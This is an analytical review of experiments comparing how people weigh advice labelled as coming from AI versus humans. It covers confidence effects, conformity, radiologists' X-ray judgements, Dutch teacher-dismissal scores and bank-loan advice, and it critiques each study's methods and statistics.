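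Here too, students mostly gave the advice too little weight. Zhang found that a uniform WOA of 0.61 would have given the best scores. When students gave the advised answer a 10% chance or less of being right, it was right 42% of the time. Students who were told the advice came from a chatbot overestimated its accuracy in elementary mathematics and underestimated it in ten other subjects. They held these expectations about an early chatbot, only months after ChatGPT appeared, so we can't infer how much students would trust a current one.

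### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments give little support to a general preference for AI. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from a human or an AI. Exactly half of the predictions were wrong, which makes the experiment a better test of overtrust than one in which all the advice is correct.

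Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of 40 wrong predictions with the AI label and 16.7 with the human label. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the standard errors, runs from about 0.3 fewer faces with the AI label to 2.7 more. A label effect of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Participants didn't give an initial answer, but random assignment still makes the comparison between labels fair. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, and people with money at stake might behave differently.

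An average can also hide differences between people. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026), a study in China, used a task similar to that in *Algorithm appreciation*, with 196 people estimating a person's weight from a photograph. Reliance on the AI increased with attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection in close relationships, while reliance on the human advisor did not change significantly. A second experiment tried to induce attachment anxiety in 248 people and found similar results. The researchers suggest that anxious people may find an AI's advice less socially threatening.

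Two other experiments compared AI or algorithmic advice with human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the estimated weight on a forecast was 0.65 when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants agreed with algorithmic and human advice about equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. The researchers infer that people needed more evidence before deciding about algorithmic advice. If so, people can be more cautious towards an algorithm even when they agree with it as often as they agree with a human.

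### When the advice differs as well as the label

A study at Osaka University found a much larger preference for AI, but its design cannot isolate the effect of the label because the estimates actually came from different sources. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) had 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. An older language model had written the rest. The students then saw either an estimate from ChatGPT (GPT-4) or another student's first answer from the same session. The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for other students.

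The two groups saw different estimates, although ChatGPT's and the students' were almost equally accurate on average. Fu and Hanaki found that participants were more likely to use advice that was further from their first answer, but moved a smaller share of the way toward it. If ChatGPT's estimates tended to lie at different distances from first answers than other students' estimates did, WOA could differ even if participants had no preference for ChatGPT. Contrary to the results of Vodrahalli and colleagues, the source was related both to whether participants used the advice and to how far they moved.

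The students' own first answers were about as accurate as either kind of advice, so the best WOA is near 0.5 if errors are independent and unbiased. By that rough standard, they gave ChatGPT about 0.09 too much weight and their fellow students about 0.17 too little, so most of the gap comes from giving too little weight to each other's advice.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added a different human advisor. WOA was 0.32 for advice from students in earlier sessions, 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.55 for linguists. A study could therefore report algorithm appreciation if it compared ChatGPT only with students, or algorithm aversion if it compared ChatGPT only with linguists.

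ChatGPT's WOA had been 0.59 in the earlier sessions. To explain the change, Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had shifted over time. Their survey provides little support for this, since the share of students who expected ChatGPT to outperform humans did not differ significantly between the two periods. The linguists' estimates received the most weight in 2025 but were on average slightly less accurate than those of ChatGPT or the students. Participants did not know that the linguists had not been paid for accuracy.

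## Confident and authoritative voices, human and machine

An impressive title can make people rely more on advice, as it may have done for Fu and Hanaki's linguists. A confident manner can do the same, and chatbots often sound confident. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models use the assertive phrasing, citations and orderly structure of expert writing, and present invented facts in the same tone as true ones. If people follow a chatbot more than they follow a hesitant colleague, its confident tone may be the reason.

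### How far people follow a confident human

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of competence. Price and Stone coined the term in 2004, in work on advisors who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. They argued that people expect more confident advice to be better even when the advisor's record suggests otherwise. Sniezek and Van Swol had found in 2001 that confident advisors were more persuasive, but following them may have been sensible, because the advisors expressed the confidence they really felt and the confident ones tended to be more accurate. The advisors also earned rewards when the people they advised were correct, and both sides knew this.

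Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, used fictitious advisors to separate confidence from accuracy. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to ten-pound bands. They then saw the band their advisor favoured and how confident the advisor was, and could revise their estimates. They had good reason to listen, because they had read that the advisor had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisors were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%. Some advisors of each kind were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five by two to four bands.

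The second experiment, with 377 people, also varied whether participants could find out how accurate the advisor was.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | WOA, confident advisor | WOA, unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, participants gave almost the same weight to advice from advisors who were always right (0.77) and always wrong (0.79), about twice the usual average of 0.39. People can therefore defer heavily to wrong advice that they believe comes from a human.

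Their deference may have been reasonable. Suppose a participant's own guesses are typically off by 15 pounds and all errors follow a bell curve. If an advisor's stated 95% confidence in a ten-pound range is accurate, the advisor is typically off by about 2.6 pounds. At 30% confidence, the typical error is about 13 pounds. The formula for combining two independent estimates gives these advisors weights of 0.97 and 0.57, and participants gave them 0.93 and 0.60. The 15-pound figure is an assumption, but the match suggests that participants took the stated confidence roughly at face value.

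Free feedback changed this. Participants then gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, while the remaining effect of confidence (0.72 against 0.63) could have been chance. Among advisors who kept being wrong, participants rated the confident ones less credible than the unsure ones (2.4 against 3.0 on a five-point scale). They still moved about halfway toward the advice of people who were wrong every time. Someone typically off by 15 pounds should give an advisor typically off by 30 a weight of only 0.2, so moving halfway looks like overreliance on a human, although the average includes the first photograph, before participants had any feedback.

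Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, participants bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five if the advisor was unsure and 0.63 times if the advisor was confident. Those who never bought feedback gave confident advisors about twice the weight of unsure ones (0.83 and 0.42), while those who bought some weighted both about equally. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

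These effects are large compared with those of source labels. Logg and colleagues also had people estimate weights from photographs, and their algorithm label raised WOA by 0.15. Raising an advisor's stated confidence from 30% to 95% increased WOA by 0.33 when there was no feedback. If the effect is proportional to the change in confidence, a gap of about 30 percentage points would match the effect of Logg's label. A study that compared a confident chatbot with a hedging human could therefore appear to show algorithm appreciation among people who have no preference for algorithms.

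### An algorithm and an analyst with the same training

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment to vary both the source of advice and something called confidence. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. In the other rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

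The experiment varied the team member's credentials, and the team member never expressed any confidence itself. In the "high confidence" version, it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". In the "low confidence" version, it was still being tested and trained. The wording was the same for the algorithm and the analyst, which is an advantage over the many label experiments that compare a purpose-built algorithm with a person picked at random.

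When the AI and the human had the same credentials, the AI had no consistent advantage. Participants switched most often for the extensively trained human, but when the advisor was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is prone to human error. Describing the advisor as extensively trained raised switching by less than two percentage points for either source.

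One of their regressions gives the AI an apparent advantage of 4.5 percentage points, but this is not evidence of a preference for AI. The regression covers 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 in which participants received no advice and could not switch. If the regression counts those rounds as decisions not to switch, they lower the average for everything other than AI. Participants switched in 23% of rounds with advice. If they had switched equally often for both sources, the average outside the AI rounds would then have been 18.4%, and the AI would have appeared to lead by 4.6 points.

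It is hard to say whether these participants relied too much on the advice. In five practice rounds they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so following a well-tested advisor was reasonable. The 23% figure also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Random advice contradicts a two-option answer about half the time, so people probably switched to the advisor's answer in closer to 45% of disagreements.

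Horowitz and Kahn's main conclusion is that automation bias peaks among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. But they calculated these estimates from the AI rounds only. Without the same estimates for the human analyst, the peak could also reflect differences in how readily people take advice from anyone.

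In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the advisor had extensive training and 4.6% when it was still in training. There was no clear difference between an AI advisor (6.5%) and a human one (6.1%). Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the rates were 12.1% for the AI and 11.1% for the human, a difference that could also be due to chance. These rates are about half the overall switching rates reported elsewhere in the paper, so comparisons between the rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

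Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, because cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers don't report the equivalent figures for wrong human advice. Cadets also switched less than the public overall, so they may resist all advice, whether it comes from AI or humans.

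They also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" by rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably includes many rounds in which nobody rejected the advice. The analysis of cadets covers 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the advised answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they would often have agreed with correct advice before seeing it.

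### Attributing more confidence to a machine

People infer confidence from behaviour as well as words, so matching the words may not be enough. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026; first released in 2023), participants watched another agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first three experiments, the agent had to decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated the choices and response times whether participants believed they were watching a person or a machine.

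| What the agent judged | Machine described as | Confidence attributed to person | Confidence attributed to machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, human-like responses | Robot | 46 | 54 |
| Faint pattern, fast and regular responses | Robot | 52 | 64 |
| Faint pattern, fast and regular responses | Computer algorithm | 48 | 57 |
| Which country has more or fewer people | Computer algorithm | 59 | 63 |
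| Emotion shown by a face | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

Participants attributed more confidence to faster answers and, in the pattern tasks, to correct ones. Beyond these effects, they usually attributed more confidence to the machine than to the person. This gap was widest early on, especially among participants who had watched the person first. In the emotion task, there was no gap on average, though participants attributed somewhat more confidence to whichever agent they saw second.

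In a further experiment, 52 people looked for the faint pattern themselves, learned what an advisor had chosen, and could then reverse their answer. They reversed it in about 30% of disagreements. The odds of a reversal were about four times as high when the advisor was the algorithm, although the two advisors were equally accurate.

That is a much larger gap than Horowitz and Kahn found, and the way the advisors were described may explain part of it. Colombatto and Fleming described the human as "another participant who previously completed this task", but said the algorithm "was built and trained to complete this task", which is a reason to expect it to be accurate. When Horowitz and Kahn described both advisors as extensively trained, people switched more often for the human, but when both were still in training, people switched more often for the AI. The tasks and participants also differed,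 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Colombatto and Fleming attribute the illusion largely to beliefs about accuracy. In their last experiment, 57 people watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then switched to the same accuracy, 65%. Participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better before, by 59 to 55. This shows that a belief about accuracy can produce an illusion of confidence. But the experiment compared two algorithms, so it can't show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from such beliefs. The advice-taking experiment didn't measure how confident the advisors seemed, so it's unclear whether perceived confidence caused the extra reversals.

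The source may also affect people's confidence in themselves. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which participants who thought their partner was a machine felt less sure of their decisions and switched answers more often, but performed no worse. Bogert and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their participants became more confident in their first guesses when they received an algorithm's advice. The results may differ because a partner and an advisor have different roles.

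### When the AI states its own confidence

Recent experiments suggest that people respond to an AI's stated confidence much as Sah and colleagues' participants responded to a human's. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept AI recommendations given with high confidence, even when these were wrong, and more likely to reject correct ones given with low confidence.

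In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after the AI was removed. Feedback during the task weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. This effect may help explain why access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident.

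None of these findings shows that people are more sensitive to an AI's confidence than to a person's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that people are more likely to ask for advice when an advisor seems confident, but that how confidence shapes reliance on generative AI remains unclear. To test for a difference, researchers would need to vary source and stated confidence independently, giving each participant advice from either an AI or a human that is either 30% or 95% sure. If higher confidence raised WOA by 0.33 for the human and 0.50 for the AI, confidence would sway people more when it came from an AI. If it raised WOA by 0.33 for both, a confident chatbot would be persuasive for the same reason as a confident person.

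To control for expressed confidence, researchers should match the two advisors' response times and where they hedge, as well as any percentages they state. Response time matters because people treat a quick answer as a confident one, and Colombatto and Fleming found this link to be stronger for the robot than for the person. Researchers should also ask participants how confident each advisor seemed. If identical messages seem more confident with an AI label, the label still caused any difference in reliance, but it may have done so by changing how people read the message. Stating an explicit confidence figure for both advisors might reduce the difference in how confident they seem.

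### Six people on video and one synthetic voice

A group can be persuasive without sounding confident if its members agree with each other. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people conform because they think the group is probably right, from normative influence, in which they conform to fit in or avoid disapproval. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judgements with an obvious answer, participants went along with a unanimous wrong group in 37% of trials.

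Machines seem to exert these pressures differently. *More Isn't Always Better* reviews research showing that people conform less to robots than to humans in simple perceptual tasks. Robots have more informational influence when the task is uncertain, such as judging emotions. Their normative influence is generally weaker, though it can increase when they look or behave more like people.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether a machine could sway people's moral judgments as much as a human group could. The researchers, from the Russian bank Sberbank's neuroscience laboratory, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six people who posed as fellow participants and gave identical scripted answers. In two other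 groups, participants heard a robotic voice that they believed belonged to an autonomous AI, though a hidden assistant was playing recordings. The voice gave only answers in one of these groups and added a sentence or two of moral reasoning in the other. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against the usual moral view. All participants answered aloud and then on a private form.

| | Human group | AI, answers only | AI with reasons |
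|---|---|---|---|
| Voices giving the scripted answer | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Advisors visible on camera | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons given | No | No | Yes |
| Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | 1.12 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| Spoken answers that differed from the private form | 56% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Venerina and colleagues found no significant difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons, and they call the two functionally equivalent, but their data are too imprecise to show equivalence. They report a standard error of 0.15 for this comparison, which gives a 95% interval from 0.40 more conformity to the humans to 0.19 more conformity to the AI. The extra conformity to the humans could therefore be larger than the 0.31 gap between the two AI groups, which the researchers treat as a substantial effect.

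Even a precise result could not isolate the effect of the advice's source, because one group saw six people agree while the others had a single advisor. The number of advisors and their agreement matter when the advisors are AIs too. *More Isn't Always Better* found that three AIs improved accuracy more than one did, and that a single dissenter on a panel weakened the pressure to conform. An AI's reasoning might be more persuasive than one person's bare answer and less persuasive than six people's matching answers, but this design could not detect either difference.

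Participants in the human group could also see the people they were disagreeing with, and those people could hear their answers. One participant who heard the AI's answers without reasons said in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The presence of other people gives someone a reason to conform whether or not they believe the advice.

More than half of the spoken answers in the human group differed from what the same people wrote on their private forms, so many participants seem to have agreed aloud without being persuaded. The size of the human group's influence therefore depends on whether the conformity index uses spoken or written answers, and the paper does not specify which in its description of the index.

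Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasoning genuinely changed people's moral judgements, whereas the human group did not. The match between participants' spoken and written answers is weak evidence for this, because answers were just as consistent among people who heard the AI give no reasons and who, the researchers say, mostly followed their own opinions. The consistency may only mean that participants felt no need to pretend in front of a machine. A stronger test would record each person's judgement before the advice and again in private some time later.

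Another difference is that the AI that came closest to the human group explained its answers and the humans did not. The comparison between the two AI groups is cleaner because they differed only in whether the voice gave reasons, and it suggests that moral arguments can make a machine's advice more persuasive. It doesn't show whether the same arguments would have been more or less persuasive coming from a human. Testing that would have required one person to give the same answers and reasons through the same kind of audio link. Researchers can also avoid the problem by showing everyone the same written advice and attributing it to either a chatbot or a human "moral advisor".

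## Doctors, public officials and bank customers

People may treat advice differently when a patient's health, somebody's job or their own money depends on the decision. Researchers have compared AI and human advice on such decisions among physicians, Dutch citizens and civil servants, and customers of a German savings bank. Only the bank customers had money at stake. The others responded to vignettes (short case descriptions), and their answers affected no patient or employee.

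| Decision | Participants | What depended on the answer | Same advice under both labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a chest X-ray | 265 physicians | Nothing | Yes |
| Which of three teachers should lose her job | 2,854 Dutch citizens and civil servants | Nothing | Yes |
| Whether to invest in a loan | 130 bank customers | A chance of being paid the result | On 4 of 10 loans |

### Physicians reading chest X-rays

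Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis with supporting findings. Six of the suggestions were right and two, chosen at random for each participant, were wrong.

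Human experts wrote all the advice. Some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and others read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the advisor had a record "on par with experts in the field".

The physicians saw the advice before giving any answer of their own. They either accepted the suggested diagnosis, with or without a small change, or rejected it and gave their own. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. The accuracy scores therefore measure how often physicians accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

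| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right diagnoses | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses | 50% | 62% |
| Physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

The first two rows are calculated from the last two and from the reported gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, which was 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

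The source label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so a fairly large effect is still possible. In the researchers' models, the odds of a correct answer differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4 in both groups. The 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors, run from about 0.9 to 2.2 for radiologists and from 1.0 to 1.9 for the other physicians. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found no difference among 37 dermatologists, an even smaller sample.

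Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians as over-relying on advice from both sources. The physicians failed to catch half or more of the wrong diagnoses. But no group read the X-rays without advice, so the study could not measure how many physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. The researchers also chose some cases to exploit known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart, and wrong advice was especially damaging in those cases.

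The totals give no sign that the less specialised physicians relied on the advice too much overall. Six of the eight suggestions were right, so a physician who accepted them all would have scored 75%. By the figures above, radiologists scored about 80% on average, so their own judgement helped. The other physicians scored about 66%, and would have done better by accepting everything. On average, they each rejected about 1.5 right diagnoses and accepted about 1.2 wrong ones. These totals count all mistakes equally, though some harm patients more than others.

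Acceptance of wrong advice also depends heavily on how hard the images are to read. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, members of the public looked for broken bones in X-rays that the researchers chose because the fractures were easy to see. They accepted wrong advice in only 26% of cases in the first experiment and 22% in the second, about half the radiologists' rate. Because the images differed in difficulty, this gap doesn't show that radiologists are more gullible than the public.

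People agreed with the AI and the humans equally often only when the human advice supposedly came from other participants. When it supposedly came from trained radiologists, people accepted correct reports that a bone was not broken slightly more often from the humans (92%) than from the AI (88%).

### Why radiologists rated the AI lower but followed it as often

The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study also rated the advice in each case on a seven-point scale. They said how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the advisor, and whether they would consult the advisor again, and the researchers averaged the four answers. Radiologists rated advice about 0.5 points lower when they thought it came from the AI. Among the other physicians, the gap was 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

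The radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but weren't noticeably less likely to follow it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, that the ratings may not have reflected the physicians' real attitudes, or that physicians may have given the answers they thought were expected.

The size of the rating gap is probably not the whole explanation. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice and accepted it about 40 percentage points less often. If their lower ratings for the AI had affected decisions at the same rate, they would have accepted its advice about 20 percentage points less often, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference that large.

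A more likely explanation is that two of the four ratings are about the advisor in general, while the decisions were about particular X-rays. A radiologist may distrust AI and not want to consult it again, yet still see the broken rib it reported. This is a guess, because the averaged score doesn't show which of the four questions produced the gap. The format may also have encouraged physicians to accept a diagnosis whatever its source, since those who rejected one had to come up with another.

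A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), found almost the reverse pattern. Its 223 physicians saw the same cases with the same two labels, but all the advice was correct, and on some X-rays arrows pointed to the abnormality. The label made no clear difference to the ratings, but physicians accepted the advice more often when they thought it came from the AI, by about 3 percentage points among radiologists and 4 among the others. Neither difference was significant within its own group. In the model combining both groups, the AI label about doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis on X-rays without arrows (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6).

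All the advice was right, so this extra reliance on the AI made physicians more accurate, but the result doesn't show what they would have done with wrong advice.

The researchers think the AI's mistakes in the first experiment may have lowered its ratings. When they compared only correct diagnoses shown without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the follow-up, while the human's was 5.28 and 5.26. Physicians who noticed some errors may have rated the AI's other advice lower too, but not Dr. Johnson's. That would fit Baines and colleagues' finding that people hold mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones. But the two experiments took place about two years apart with different physicians, whose views of AI may have differed for other reasons.

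Ratings are therefore a poor measure of reliance. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as written by an AI than when it was labeled as written by a human. Advice labeled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no higher than advice labeled as the AI's alone. The participants only rated the advice, and the radiologists' behaviour suggests they might still have followed it.

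### Dismissing a teacher on the strength of a score

A public official who receives a computed risk score usually has other evidence too, such as a case file or a colleague's report. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested what people do when the score conflicts with that evidence. They argued that earlier experiments on algorithmic risk scores in criminal courts could not show automation bias for two reasons. Those experiments compared people who received a score with people who received no advice, so a human expert's score might have had the same influence. They also gave participants no evidence that contradicted the algorithm.

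Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore used the stricter definition of automation bias, under which people show it only if they follow an algorithm more than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both. Kahn and colleagues used the looser definition.

Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch high school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, but the school could keep only two, and the participant had to choose which teacher to let go. The design drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good reputation who lost her job because of an algorithm's score. Ordinary citizens are realistic participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

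For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the negative evaluation, so participants couldn't follow both the scores and the evaluations.

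| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation. In the first two studies, the source of the score made no significant difference. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two studies, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 2.5 percentage points lower for the algorithm to 3.7 points higher, so a large preference for the algorithm is unlikely in this task.

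Scores had so little influence here that the label could have little effect. About 8% of participants dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the negative evaluation. Some of them must have been answering carelessly or weighing the information in unusual ways, and the same is probably true of some who seemed to follow the score. A preference for the algorithm would have been easier to detect in a task where half the participants followed the consultants.

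The contradictory evidence was also a human opinion, so one group chose between a person and an algorithm, and the other between two sets of people. Someone who dislikes overruling a colleague in favour of a machine might behave differently if that evidence were, say, the teacher's exam results.

These studies test only the comparative claim. The teachers were fictional, so no choice was right or wrong, and following the scores can't count as an error. Participants who believed the 95% figure had good reason to follow the scores, since nobody told them how accurate the written evaluations were. They may even have given the scores too little weight.

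In the third study, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of the government's use of algorithms.

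Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' reluctance mainly to the scandal. As evidence, they report that among the 498 civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But that group is small, and people who hadn't heard of government algorithms may differ from the rest in other ways. Nobody ran the same survey with civil servants before the scandal. The studies found no automation bias among citizens or officials, and they suggest only that officials' reactions to an algorithm may depend on recent news.

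### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Research on American courts gave them reason to expect it. They report that Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky courts found that judges accepted low risk scores for white defendants more often than similar scores for Black defendants. Green and Chen found a related pattern in experiments with members of the public. Neither Stevenson nor Green and Chen compared the algorithm with a human advisor.

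In the second and third studies, the researchers varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the time she had a typical Dutch surname. Otherwise she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
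|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

When the algorithm and consultant conditions are combined, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as support for selective adherence. They had also predicted that the name would matter more when the score came from an algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might make people feel free to act on their prejudices. Instead, the name mattered more when the score came from consultants, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

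The evidence for selective adherence is weak. The difference among citizens is significant only in a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.083. The difference was also no longer significant among participants who had correctly identified the source and the score, though this group was smaller.

Among civil servants the difference reversed, and they were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also say that officials answering a survey on a government-linked panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Either could be true, but the original difference was weak in one sample and reversed in a larger one, so it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

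If selective adherence is real, researchers measuring overtrust in AI could mistake prejudice for deference to machines when participants see only an algorithm's advice about members of a minority. Researchers can separate the two by varying both the source of the advice and the person it concerns, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did.

### Bank customers and a banker with the final say

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen.

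They then showed a selection of past loans to 27 of the bank's own advisors. Each banker judged ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and made a final recommendation to invest or not, which could differ from the AI's. The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw its risk estimates and in 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

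In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers at two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, received advice on all ten, and decided again. One group received the AI's advice, and a second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but read only that it came from a banker. The analysis covers 130 customers, about 43 in each group.

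The stakes were real but modest. For each loan, customers chose whether to invest or keep €100 supplied by the researchers, so they risked none of their own savings. Their payout depended on whether the borrower had repaid. A lottery selected twenty customers, about one in seven, to be paid for one of their decisions, picked at random. They received €108 on average.

Yang and colleagues estimate that final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had been involved, after adjusting for differences between loans, customers and the advice itself. This is a preference for human involvement, the opposite of overtrust in AI. The 95% interval for the estimate, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 6 to 25 points.

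### How closely the bank's advice matched

The customers in these two groups received different advice on some loans because the researchers passed on what the AI and the bankers had actually recommended. The recommendations differed on whether to invest in two of the ten loans and on the risk rating of six. For one loan, both recommended investing, but the AI rated the risk very low and the banker rated it high. A statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if its assumptions are right.

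Four loans allow a cleaner test, because the recommendation and the risk rating were the same in both groups.

| Decisions that matched the advice | AI alone | Banker working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four loans with identical advice, before customers saw it | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| Four loans with identical advice, after customers saw it | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| Online experiment with identical advice on all ten loans, after participants saw it | 65% | 71% |

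On these four loans, the AI's advice had no net effect on customers' decisions, while the same advice from a banker raised agreement by about 14 percentage points. Comparing only final decisions would have shown an 11-point gap, but not that customers had hardly moved toward the AI's advice. All four recommendations turned out to be right, so the cleanest part of the field experiment shows that customers neglected good advice from the AI. It can't show how they would have treated identical bad advice from each source.

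The descriptions of the advisors also differed. Customers who had a banker read that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The AI's description lacked this assurance but included a test result, that the AI had identified 70% of defaulting borrowers. Customers also received the banker's advice inside their own branch, where they may already have known and trusted the staff. Any of these differences could have favoured the banker.

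The two groups with a banker are the best matched for comparison because they received identical advice on all ten loans. Customers who knew about the AI's role followed the advice about 5 percentage points less often than those who didn't, a difference that could be chance. Mentioning the AI therefore did little to discourage customers when a banker was involved. In the ratings of medical advice, however, a human and an AI together scored no better than an AI alone. Knowing that a banker has the final say may reassure people more than a "human + AI" label does.

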